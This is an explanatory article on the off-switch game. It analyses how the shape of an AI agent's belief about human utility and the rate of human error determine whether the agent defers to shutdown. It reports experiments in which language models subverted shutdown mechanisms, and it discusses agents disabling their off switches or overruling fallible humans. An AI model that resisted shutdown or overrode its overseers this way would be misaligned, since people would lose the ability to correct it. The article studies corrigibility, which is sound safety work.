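# How the Shape of an Agent's Reward Uncertainty Determines Whether It Defers to Humans

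## The off-switch game and why uncertainty favours asking

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that a human can turn off, and of the reasons the machine might have for allowing it. It comes from AI safety research, where it is a simple test case for the larger problem of building capable systems that are corrigible, meaning that they accept human correction and shutdown without resisting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model. Later papers have extended it, re-proved its main result and disputed what that result is useful for.

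The worry behind the off-switch game is older than the model. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it cannot reach the goal while it is off. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". There is now some experimental evidence of this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites experiments in which the language models Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

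One early remedy, which Nate Soares and colleagues studied in 2015, was to adjust the machine's goal so that it would tolerate the switch. The best they could get was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. In the off-switch game, the machine instead works for the human's benefit without knowing exactly what that benefit is.

### The game

The game has two players, a human and an agent, and the agent is considering one action. Let U be the value of that action to the human relative to shutdown, which is worth zero. The agent moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling the switch), switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and then following the human's decision to allow it or switch the agent off.

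| The agent's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

The payoffs in the table are the human's, and the agent's only aim is to maximise them, so the two players have no conflict of interest. The human knows U but cannot write her preferences down completely for the agent, so the agent relies on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of U. Its uncertainty could also come from missing facts about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that an agent with perfect knowledge of her preferences might still lack some fact that she has, and so choose an action she knows to be disastrous.

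The off-switch game is deliberately simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, as a toy model of messier situations, in this case ones with many people, many machines, deception and physical coercion. The game also assumes that the agent picks whichever option has the highest expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts this assumption for the sake of argument but observes that nothing in the transformer architecture, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

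### A hotel booking

Neth retells an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about U is uniform between −40 and 60, which means every value in that range is equally likely and no value outside it is possible.

The mean of such a belief is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, which is 10 here. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as U and is about 29 for the hotel. The support is the set of values to which the belief gives any probability, here −40 to 60. The tails are the regions far from the mean on either side, where the unusually bad and unusually good outcomes lie. Rob's belief gives no probability to values below −40 or above 60, whereas the tails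 of a bell curve thin out quickly without ever reaching zero, and those of some other beliefs thin out much more slowly. Two beliefs can have the same mean and variance but differ in their support, their tails and their number of peaks.

If Rob had to choose between booking and doing nothing, only the mean value of booking would matter. That mean is 10 and doing nothing is worth 0, so Rob would book. More generally, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) explains that an agent facing uncertainty about its objective that nothing can resolve may as well pursue the average of the possible objectives. That shortcut no longer works once the agent can get more evidence about the true objective.

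Asking Alice is a way to get evidence. Suppose she approves the booking whenever U is zero or more and refuses otherwise. She approves with probability 0.6, and U then averages 30. She refuses with probability 0.4, and the result is 0. So deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, against 10 for booking without asking. The extra 8 comes entirely from her refusals, which remove a 40% chance of a harm averaging 20.

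The incentive to defer, written Δ, is this difference in general form. With E[U] for the mean of the belief,

Δ = (expected value of deferring) − max(E[U], 0).

The second term is the value of the better of the agent's two other options: acting at once, worth E[U], or switching off, worth 0. For the hotel, Δ = 18 − 10 = 8. The agent defers if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it acts at once when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative.

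### With a rational human, asking never hurts

The human is rational if she does what Alice did, allowing the action when U is zero or more and switching the agent off when U is negative. Under the paper's Theorem 1, Δ is never negative if the human is rational, whatever the agent believes. If the agent's belief also gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive, so deferring is better than every alternative.

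The proof is by cases on the value of U. If U is positive, the human allows the action, so deferring gives the same result as acting and a better one than switching off. If U is negative, she stops the action, so deferring gives the same result as switching off and a better one than acting. Deferring is therefore at least as good as either alternative at every value of U, and so also on average over the agent's belief. If U could have either sign, deferring is strictly better on average than both alternatives, because it beats switching off when U is positive and acting when U is negative.

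An agent can have reason to defer even when it is fairly confident. Neth moves the hotel belief up to a range from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the room. Booking outright is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but Δ has dropped from 8 to 0.5. Both beliefs are uniform over a range 100 wide and so have the same variance, yet the incentive to defer is sixteen times as large under the first. "More uncertainty means more deference" is therefore true of the off-switch game only if uncertainty means something other than variance alone.

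The theorem depends on the human's decision tracking U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast that decision with a lightning strike. Suppose a random event, independent of U, lets the action go ahead with probability p and otherwise shuts the agent down. Waiting for it is then worth p × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so waiting is never better than both acting and switching off. An agent that regards its off switch as a random hazard therefore has an incentive to disable it. In the original hotel example, if a fair coin decided instead of Alice, waiting would be worth 5 to Rob, half of what booking is worth.

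By Corollary 1, an agent certain of U finds deferring optimal only if the human is rational. If the agent is sure that U = 5, acting is worth 5. Deferring is worth 5 times the probability that the human says yes, which is less than 5 if there is any chance of a mistaken no. If the agent is sure that U = −5, its best choice is to switch itself off, and any chance of a mistaken yes makes deferring worse. Even if the human never makes mistakes, deferring only ties with what the agent would have done anyway, so the agent has no positive reason to keep the switch working.

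So an agent's deference is more fragile when it is certain of what the human wants than when it is unsure. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a more elaborate version of the game, in which the agent first learns about the human's utilities from her choices. The agent always stays under the supervision of a rational human, but when her rationality is limited, they prove that it does so only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about her utilities. A system that outputs a single best estimate of what she wants does not meet that condition.

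### Free information, and an answer that binds

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning behind Theorem 1 "exactly analogous" to the classic result in decision theory that information has non-negative expected value. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

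Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing after learning which of several mutually exclusive facts is true. Write p(E) for the probability of learning fact E, and f for an option. Then

Σ p(E) · max over f of E[f | E] ≥ max over f of E[f].

The right side is the expected value of the option that looks best now. The left side is the expected value of learning E first and then choosing the option that looks best, averaged over what the agent might learn. The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore what it learns and keep its original choice, which on average does exactly as well as choosing now. Switching when the evidence favours another option can only add to that.

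The theorem assumes that the information is free and that getting it does not alter the options or their values. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Neth doubts that real agents will meet these conditions. Rob's proposal might itself change what Alice wants. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so a practical agent will at best approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will, in some situations, expect to do better by refusing free information.

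How much this threatens deference depends on whether the agent hands over the decision or hears the human's answer and then chooses for itself. An agent that has handed over the decision only has to obey, so it doesn't need to update correctly on the answer. Neth makes the same distinction. The danger is that Alice's answer is wrong if it takes effect automatically, but if Rob hears the answer and then chooses, the danger is that he may not value hearing it.

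The analogy with Good's theorem also breaks down here. An agent that only learns the human's answer keeps the option of overruling her, which a deferring agent has given up. This makes no difference while the human is rational, because the agent would never gain by overruling her. But if her answers occasionally mislead, an agent that can overrule her may do better than one that defers.

Suppose Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time, and Rob is again the confident version, with U between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40, but deferring is worth only 39.68, because Rob loses more from mistaken refusals of a good hotel than it gains from justified refusals of a bad one. If Rob instead hears the answer and then decides freely, a refusal lowers the expected value of booking to about 2.8. That is still above zero, so Rob books the hotel even when Alice refuses, and its listening is no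 use to her. Listening is worth exactly 40 to Rob, no less than booking without asking, as Good's theorem requires.

Neth calls the remaining incentive to listen "cold comfort", and that seems right. An off switch is worth having because it works when the agent disagrees, and the general value of information gives an agent no reason to accept such a switch. Theorem 1 does give it a reason, but only if the human never errs. If she might err, the agent's belief about U matters a great deal. Neth argues that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but they now seem to need to specify the agent's prior belief about those preferences correctly instead.

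Theorem 1 gives the sign of Δ for a rational human but not its size. The size determines how much human error, or how large a penalty for asking, there can be before deferring stops being the better choice. Δ is 8 points under Rob's original belief but only half a point under the confident one, which a 2% error rate is enough to eliminate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated Δ for bell-shaped beliefs. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that a bell curve is often not a natural assumption, and extended the analysis to any belief. Which features of a belief determine the size of Δ, and when does Δ become negative?

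## Expected gain and expected loss, the two numbers behind the incentive

With a rational human, the size of Δ depends on only two numbers. The expected gain, G, is the average of max(U, 0), which counts good outcomes at full value and bad ones as zero. The expected loss, L, is the average of max(−U, 0), which counts only the harms, as positive numbers. For the original hotel booking, G = 18 and L = 8. Wängberg and colleagues base their analysis on the components of G and L, which are the probability that U is positive or negative and its average value in each case.

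The mean of the belief is what the good outcomes contribute minus what the bad ones take away, so acting at once is worth G − L. A rational human lets the good outcomes through and blocks the bad ones, so deferring is worth G. Therefore

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

If G is larger than L, the agent would act without asking, so asking lets it avoid the expected loss, L. If L is larger, it would switch itself off without asking, so asking lets it recover the expected gain, G.

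For an agent that leans towards acting, then, the size of the good outcomes doesn't affect the incentive to defer, so doubt about whether an action is good or very good gives the agent no reason to ask. An action with a 90% chance of being worth 5 and a 10% chance of being worth −10 has G = 4.5 and L = 1, so Δ = 1. If the good outcome is worth 500 instead of 5, the variance of the belief grows more than a thousandfold, but Δ is still 1.

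Moving a whole belief upwards without changing its shape raises G and lowers L, so the smaller of the two, Δ, is largest where they are equal, at a mean of zero. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, credits this result to Mehrez and Stulman (1982). The hotel belief would give Δ = 12.5 if centred on zero, compared with 8 for the original version, centred on 10, and 0.5 for the confident version, centred on 40. Above a mean of zero, Δ equals L, and each small step upwards lowers it by the size of the step times the current probability of harm. That probability shrinks as the belief moves up, so Δ falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

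### What an agent will pay to ask

Asking usually causes at least a short delay or takes a minute of the human's attention. Let c be how much this reduces her utility, in the same units as U, and suppose the reduction is the same whatever she answers. Deferring is then worth G − c, and the agent asks only when min(G, L) exceeds c. If c is one point, Rob still asks Alice under its original belief but books without asking under the confident one.

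Decision analysts know this calculation from the two-action linear-loss problem, in which someone chooses between a sure payoff and an uncertain one and can pay for information first. In Bickel's example, an oil company is deciding whether to drill a well. Its belief about the well's value is a normal distribution with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, which leaves a 31% chance of losing money. Not drilling, like shutdown, is worth zero. If the company cares only about expected value, learning the well's true value before deciding is worth $3.96 million, which is L.

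The company can buy a seismic survey for $2 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million, but the survey's result has a correlation of only 0.5 with the well's value. Bickel's formula for imperfect information makes such a survey worth about $0.83 million, which is less than its price. Similarly, min(G, L) is the most a human's answer can be worth to an agent, and the agent gets the full amount only if the human makes no mistakes.

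### Better in every case

Theorem 1 concerns expected value, but the argument behind it compares max(U, 0) with the agent's other two payoffs case by case, without using probabilities. One option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. If U could be positive or negative, deferring to a rational human weakly dominates both alternatives, so any agent that never picks a weakly dominated option will defer, whatever the shape of its belief about U.

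This argument covers many agents that do not maximise expected value. An agent might judge each option by its worst case. For the original hotel, the worst case is −40 for booking and 0 for both deferring and switching off. If the agent also respects dominance, it breaks the tie by deferring. An agent with several candidate beliefs about U and no way of choosing among them would reach the same answer under each. The argument works even for a belief whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

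Some familiar rules violate dominance. Suppose an agent scores each option by its mean minus 0.2 times its variance, and U is 20 or −20 with equal chance. Deferring leads to 20 or 0, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, so its score is −10. Switching off scores 0. This agent would switch itself off even though deferring is never worse and could gain 20, because its rule penalizes variance that comes from a possible gain.

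If asking reduces the agent's utility by any amount c, however small, deferring is no longer dominant. If U turns out to be 30, for example, an agent that asked gets 30 − c, while acting without asking would have given it 30. Whether the agent should defer then depends again on the probabilities and on how it weighs them. The same is true if the human might err, so the size of min(G, L) matters for a realistic agent.

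### When more uncertainty means a larger incentive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that more uncertainty gives the agent a stronger incentive to preserve its off switch. But as the two hotel beliefs showed, this requires a measure of uncertainty other than variance alone. Economists faced the same problem with risk, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared four definitions. One distribution might be riskier than another because it equals the other plus noise, because every risk-averse person likes it less, because it has more weight in the tails, or because it has a larger variance. They proved that the first three definitions are equivalent and that the variance definition differs from them.

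The tail-weight definition is based on a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution outwards on both sides without changing the mean. Applying such a spread to the agent's belief never lowers Δ. To prove this using the noise definition, let X be the value of the action under the original belief, and let X + Z be its value under the spread belief, where the noise Z averages zero for every value of X.

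The function max(u, 0) is flat up to zero and then rises, so it is convex: a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. So for each fixed X,

E[max(X + Z, 0) | X] ≥ max(X + E[Z | X], 0) = max(X, 0).

Averaging over X shows that the spread cannot lower G. The spread leaves the mean, G − L, unchanged, so L and min(G, L) each rise by the same amount as G. Rothschild and Stiglitz worked with distributions on a bounded interval, but this argument needs only a finite mean. They used Jensen's inequality for concave functions, which reverses its direction, to show that a risk-averse person dislikes every such spread. An agent with access to a rational human can gain from a spread because the human's veto removes the bad outcomes.

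A spread sometimes leaves the incentive unchanged. Suppose U is −2 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.75, which gives a mean of 4 and L = 0.5. Splitting the 6 into equal chances of 1 and 11 raises the variance from 12 to about 31 but leaves L at 0.5, because the human would approve either way. Splitting the 6 into equal chances of −4 and 16 instead raises L to 2. A spread increases the incentive only if it can move U across zero or away from exactly zero.

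Deferring corresponds to a call option in finance, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price. An option to buy U at a price of zero pays max(U, 0). Rasmusen's *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?* (2007) states the standard theorem that an option's value does not fall when the asset undergoes a mean-preserving spread. Rasmusen tried to establish when the value strictly rises, but later added a note that several of the paper's results are false. *Some new results on when extra risk strictly increases an option's value* (2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a strict increase.

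The theorem does not always extend to market prices. Robert Merton argued in 1973 that an option is worth at least as much when the underlying stock is riskier, but his proof relied on restrictive assumptions about how the market prices payoffs, and *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities* gives a counterexample. An agent that averages U over its own belief does not have this problem.

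### Uncertainty about something other than U

More uncertainty does not always make information more valuable. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information* (Plummer, 1985) reviews the early results on this question. J. P. Gould found a counterexample in 1974, but also proved that a mean-preserving spread raises the value of information if the payoff is linear in the uncertain quantity. The off-switch game meets this condition because the payoff from acting is U, the uncertain quantity itself.

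Plummer's example shows how the relation can fail. A firm has to decide how much of an input to buy without knowing a, a number that affects its productivity. Productivity is highest at a = 1 and equally low at 0.1 and 1.9. If a is 0.1, 1 or 1.9 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, learning a in advance is worth $11.51 to the firm. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, which is a mean-preserving spread, learning a is worth only $6.98. The spread makes the firm less certain about a but more certain that productivity will be low, and a affects profit only through productivity.

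The same thing can happen to an agent whose uncertainty is about a fact and only indirectly about U. Say Rob proposes to set a room to 21 degrees, which is worth 1 to Alice if 21 is the temperature she likes and −2 if she likes 18 or 24. If Rob gives 21 a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, then G = 0.8 and L = 0.4, so Δ = 0.4. If it gives 21 a probability of 0.1 and the other two 0.45 each, it knows much less about Alice's taste, but Δ falls to 0.1, because Rob is now 90% sure that 21 degrees is wrong and would drop the proposal. Extra uncertainty has to widen the spread of U to increase deference.

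Changing the agent's options also changes the value of an answer. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) proves that a change to a decision problem makes all information more valuable if and only if it makes the agent's best achievable payoff a more convex function of its belief. In the off-switch game, that payoff is max(E[U], 0), which bends only at zero. Replacing shutdown with a familiar hotel of known value would move the bend and could make asking more or less valuable. Under Rob's original belief about the expensive hotel, asking Alice was worth 8 when the alternative was shutdown. Asking her to choose between the two hotels is worth about 10.1 if the familiar one is worth 15 to her, and 2 if it is worth 40.

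### Why variance does not settle it

One belief can have four times the variance of another but give only a fifth of the incentive to defer. Suppose first that U is 1 or −1 with equal chance. The variance is 1 and G = L = 0.5, so Δ = 0.5. Now suppose that U is 0 with probability 0.99, and 20 or −20 with probability 0.005 each. The variance is 4, but G and L are both 0.005 × 20 = 0.1, so Δ = 0.1.

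The reason is that variance squares distances and Δ does not. Since G + L is the average size of U ignoring its sign, E|U|, and G − L is the mean, the formula for Δ can also take the form

Δ = (E|U| − |E[U]|) / 2.

When a belief has mean zero, a rare outcome of 20 counts 400 times as much towards the variance as an outcome of 1, but only 20 times as much towards Δ.

Neither belief is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that their ordering is partial, so it leaves many pairs of distributions with the same mean unranked. For one belief to be a spread of another, its expected shortfall must be at least as large below every threshold, but the incentive to defer depends only on the shortfall below one threshold, the value of shutdown. If shutdown were worth −10 instead of 0, say because the agent was halfway through a delicate repair, the ranking of the two incentives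 would reverse. An agent with the first belief would have no reason to ask, since even its bad outcome is better than stopping, and an agent with the second would have a Δ of 0.05.

Variance ranks beliefs correctly when they differ only in how far they are stretched around the same mean, because stretching is a mean-preserving spread. Bell curves with the same mean differ only in this way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew their conclusion from plots of bell curves.

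### How much the mean and variance leave open

Suppose a designer knows only the mean m and the standard deviation σ of an agent's belief, with m above zero. Then L can lie anywhere from 0 to

(√(σ² + m²) − m) / 2.

Herbert Scarf developed the method behind this bound in 1958, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, to work out how much of an item a shopkeeper should buy in anticipation of demand. The shopkeeper knows the mean and variance of demand but not its distribution, and prepares for the worst distribution with that mean and variance. According to *Minimax Distribution Free Procedure for Inventory Models*, Guillermo Gallego later put the result for expected shortages in the form above. A shortage is the amount by which demand exceeds stock, just as a harm is the amount by which U falls below zero.

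When m is above zero, Δ equals L, so the formula for Δ gives L = (E|U| − m)/2. E|U| is at most √E[U²] = √(σ² + m²), so L is at most (√(σ² + m²) − m)/2. The expected loss reaches this limit when |U| is constant, which means the belief has two possible values, one good and one bad, at equal distances from zero. The expected loss is zero under a different two-valued belief, in which U is either 0 or (σ² + m²)/m, with probabilities that give a mean of m.

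The table gives both extremes for a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean | Smallest L | A belief that gives it | Largest L | The belief that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | arbitrarily close to 0 | almost always 0, very rarely a huge gain or an equally huge harm | 0.5 | 1 or −1, equally likely |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 0.207 | 1.41, or −1.41 with probability 0.146 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.33, or 0 with probability 0.1 | 0.081 | 3.16, or −3.16 with probability 0.026 |

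If the mean is exactly zero, the expected loss L can be arbitrarily small, but it is 0 only if the agent is certain. Two beliefs can both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 but give different incentives to ask. An agent that believes the reward is either 0 or 2 gains nothing by asking, while one that believes it is either 1.41 or −1.41 can expect to gain 0.207.

The bound needs a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed beliefs lack. In *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand*, Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Verseveldt (2024) derive sharp bounds of the same kind from the mean and other measures of dispersion. They too reduce the search for the extreme cases to distributions with two possible values.

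The bound is most useful to a designer for ruling out deference. Setting the upper limit equal to the cost of asking and rearranging shows that an agent with mean m will ask at cost c only if σ² is greater than 4c(m + c). With a mean of 10 and a cost of 1, the standard deviation must be above about 6.6. No standard deviation is large enough to guarantee that the agent will ask, because the variance could lie entirely among the good outcomes.

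Rob's two beliefs about the hotel have the same standard deviation, about 29. With a mean of 10, the largest possible L is 10.3, and Rob's L is 8, more than three quarters of that. For the confident belief, with a mean of 40, the limit is 4.7 but L is only 0.5, because this belief gives no probability to values below −10 and nearly all of its variance comes from outcomes that Alice would welcome.

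## Human mistakes and how reliable the human must be

Theorem 1 needs a human who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability ε, the error rate, whatever the value of U. She then lets through a fraction 1 − ε of the good outcomes and a fraction ε of the bad ones, so deferring is worth

(1 − ε)G − εL.

Acting at once is still worth G − L, and switching off is still worth 0. Deferring therefore beats acting when

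(1 − ε)L > εG,

and it beats switching off when (1 − ε)G > εL. The left side of the first condition is the harm that the human prevents by rightly refusing, and the right side is the benefit that she blocks by mistake.

When the mean of the belief is positive, the first condition is the stricter one. Rearranging it gives the largest error rate at which the agent will still defer:

ε < L / (G + L).

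When the mean is negative, G replaces L on the top of the fraction. One formula covers both cases:

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L).

Each percentage point of error therefore takes 1% of the average stake, G + L, off the incentive to defer.

For the confident version of Rob, who believes that U lies between −10 and 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. The threshold is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, which matches Neth's figure for the same example. Under Rob's original belief, from −40 to 60, the threshold is 8/26, or about 31%. If the belief were centred on zero, the threshold would be 50%, because an agent with no initial preference gains from asking anyone who is right more than half the time.

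When the human can make mistakes, the size of the good outcomes affects whether an agent defers, even if the agent leans towards acting. The earlier action had a 90% chance of being worth 5 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, so the agent would defer only if the human's error rate was below 18%. If the 5 is raised to 500, that limit falls to 0.2%, because each mistaken refusal then loses 500.

Spreading a belief around an unchanged mean still helps. Such a spread raises G and L by the same amount, d, and so raises Δ by (1 − 2ε)d, which is never negative if the human is better than a coin. It follows that the bound on L from the mean m and standard deviation σ also bounds the tolerable error rate, at

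(1 − m/√(σ² + m²)) / 2

for a positive mean. With a standard deviation of 1, this is 14.6% at a mean of 1 and 2.6% at a mean of 3. An agent with the second belief will not defer to a human who errs 3% of the time, whatever the belief's shape.

### The agent's prior matters again

Alice's answer can mislead Rob in several ways. Neth starts with a noisy channel, over which Rob hears "yes" when Alice said "no". Alice might also lie, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceive herself about what she wants, and a clearer channel would not prevent either. If designers built Rob to assign no probability to misleading answers, Rob would have a poor model of human psychology and would do badly at tasks that require a good one, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

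Making Alice more reliable doesn't restore the guarantee either. Unless she never errs, Rob can be confident enough about U that he does better by not asking her. If he believes that U lies between −1 and 99, asking is better only if she errs less than about once in 10,000 decisions.

So whether Rob defers depends on where its belief came from. Suppose Alice errs 5% of the time and the original belief is accurate, but Rob has ended up with the confident one. Rob books without asking, which is worth 10 under the accurate belief, while asking would have been worth 16.7. Neth borrows a higher-stakes case from Russell, in which an AI is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI also suspects that people's answers might mislead it, it may go ahead without asking anyone.

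One reply is that an agent ought to overrule an unreliable human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, likewise defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between them.

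Neth grants that overruling the human looks acceptable from outside when the agent has a reasonable prior, but with a strange prior the same reasoning can look terrible. This seems right as an objection to a guarantee. The toddler case is persuasive because we already know the car's belief is sound, but people most need an off switch when the agent's belief is unsound.

The threshold suggests that some errors in the prior matter much more than others. If the confident Rob assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to a harm of 10,000 and the rest of its belief stays the same, L rises from 0.5 to about 10.5, and the tolerable error rate rises from 1.2% to about 21%. Designers who want deference in dangerous cases therefore mainly need the agent to give serious harms enough probability. That is a smaller task than getting its whole belief about human preferences right, though still not easy.

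Designers could also stop relying on the agent's calculation. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no expected benefit from the agent's other tasks can outweigh it. The agent would then obey regardless of the prior or the error rate, but it would also obey the toddler. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to greatly reduce performance.

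### Two error rates and five statistics

A human can refuse a good action or allow a bad one, and she may be more prone to one mistake than the other. Let ε₊ be the probability that she refuses when U is positive, and ε₋ the probability that she allows the action when U is negative. Deferring is then worth

(1 − ε₊)G − ε₋L.

Subtracting G − L from the value of deferring shows that deferring beats acting when (1 − ε₋)L > ε₊G. Deferring beats switching off when (1 − ε₊)G > ε₋L.

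This is the main result of Wängberg and colleagues, in different notation. They showed that five statistics determine the agent's choice, whatever the shape of its belief: the probability that U is positive, U's average value when positive, its average value when negative, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The first three give G and L, and the last two give the error rates.

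The paper's printed formulas contain slips. In the statement of the main theorem, the term for harms uses the probability of a correct refusal, where the proof uses the probability of a mistaken approval. The printed condition for preferring to act also omits a term and could never hold without it.

For an agent that leans towards acting, a human's wrongful refusals weaken the incentive to defer much more than wrongful approvals do. Suppose Alice approves every good hotel but also half of the bad ones. For the confident Rob, Δ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it still asks her. If she instead catches every bad hotel but refuses 2% of the good ones, Δ is 0.5 − 0.02 × 40.5 = −0.31, and Rob books without asking. The effect is reversed for an agent that leans towards switching itself off.

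Wängberg and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who, with some probability, is trying to minimise her own utility. Benavoli and colleagues call this unrealistic. It is unrealistic as psychology, but this doesn't affect the calculation, because with only two options every mistake means picking the worse one. A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the human's mistakes are independent of the size of U once its sign is given, so she is as likely to approve a disastrous action as a slightly harmful one.

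### An identity for any belief and any pattern of mistakes

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. Deferring is worth the average of π(U) × U. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and it equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. So

E[π(U)U] = Cov(U, π(U)) + E[π(U)] × m,

where m is the mean of the belief.

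If m is positive, the agent's alternative is to act, which is worth m. Subtracting m leaves the covariance minus m × (1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the human stops an action the agent would have taken. If m is negative, the alternative is to switch off, worth 0. What remains is the covariance minus |m| × E[π(U)], and E[π(U)] is now the probability that she allows an action the agent would have dropped. In both cases

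Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |m| × (probability that the human overrules the agent).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this identity for bell-shaped beliefs, where the covariance takes a special form, but it holds for any belief with a finite mean. They interpret the second term as the loss the agent would expect if it were switched off at random. The covariance is what the human adds by responding to U, so it is zero when shutdown is random.

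Under Rob's original belief, a rational Alice overrules it 40% of the time and m is 10, so the second term is 4. Under the confident belief, she overrules it 10% of the time and m is 40, so the second term is again 4. The two incentives therefore differ only in the covariance, which is 12 for the original belief and 4.5 for the confident one. If Alice errs 2% of the time, the covariance under the confident belief falls to 4.32 and the second term rises to 4.64, which makes Δ negative.

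The identity also limits how often an agent will accept being overruled. Let q be the probability that the human overrules it. Because π(U) always lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most √(q(1 − q)), and the covariance is at most σ times that. Δ can be positive only if this exceeds |m|q, which rearranges to

q < σ² / (σ² + m²).

With a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 50% at a mean of 1 and 10% at a mean of 3. This limit applies to any belief and any pattern of human mistakes. It may be easier to use than the limit on ε, because a developer can count how often people overrule a system without knowing who was right.

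### Which decisions the human gets wrong

If the error rate varies with U, write it as ε(U). Each mistake costs the size of U, so

Δ = min(G, L) − E[ε(U) × |U|].

The threshold L/(G + L) still works for an agent with a positive mean if the error rate weights each decision by its stakes. An unweighted error rate can be badly misleading.

Suppose U is 1 or −1 with probability 0.45 each, 20 with probability 0.08 and −20 with probability 0.02. The mean is 1.2, G is 2.05 and L is 0.85, so the threshold is about 29%. The table compares three humans who each make the wrong decision 5% of the time overall.

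| Where she makes mistakes | Error rate when the stake is 1 | Error rate when the stake is 20 | Expected cost of mistakes | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 5% | 5% | 0.145 | 0.705 |
| Only in small matters | 5.6% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Only in large matters | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | −0.15 |

The third human makes the right choice in 90% of cases and chooses at random, with even odds of being right, in the other 10%. Weighted by stakes, her error rate is about 34%, and the agent does better by acting without asking her.

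Most models of the off-switch game assume the second pattern. The fallible human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper errs mainly in "unimportant" situations, with probability 1/(1 + exp(|U|/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. This assumption is generous because the expected utility lost to mistakes at stake |U| is |U|/(1 + exp(|U|/β)), which never exceeds about 0.28β however large the stake. The agent therefore defers whenever min(G, L) is above 0.28β, and extreme outcomes can increase the incentive to defer while adding almost nothing to the expected utility lost to mistakes.

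In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study two related models of human error. In one, random noise affects the human's judgement of how good each option is, so she picks at random between equally good options and almost always picks the better one when they differ greatly. In the other, she cannot tell two options apart when the gap between them is below some limit. They also simulated 1,000 games in which an agent learned the human's utilities from 30 noisy choices. An agent that kept only a single best estimate never deferred. The other three methods tracked uncertainty with varying accuracy but led to similar decisions.

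Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks that expose four well-known biases, including anchoring and base-rate neglect. Raising the payment for good answers a hundredfold, to more than a month's income, made the students take 40% longer to respond, but their performance improved very slightly or not at all.

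That result favours a constant error rate over a falling one, at least for errors of reasoning. It doesn't refute the falling rate, because the experiment changed the reward for a right answer but not the difficulty of the questions. A large U can also make the right answer more obvious. For example, most people would spot that a plan to demolish their house is bad, even without an incentive to concentrate.

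The third pattern is plausible when the large stakes come from rare or unfamiliar events. *High Stakes Decision Making*, written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, argues that people inherently struggle to contemplate unlikely but very serious threats and to protect themselves against them. An overseer might judge routine proposals well but have no experience with the one that could cause a catastrophe.

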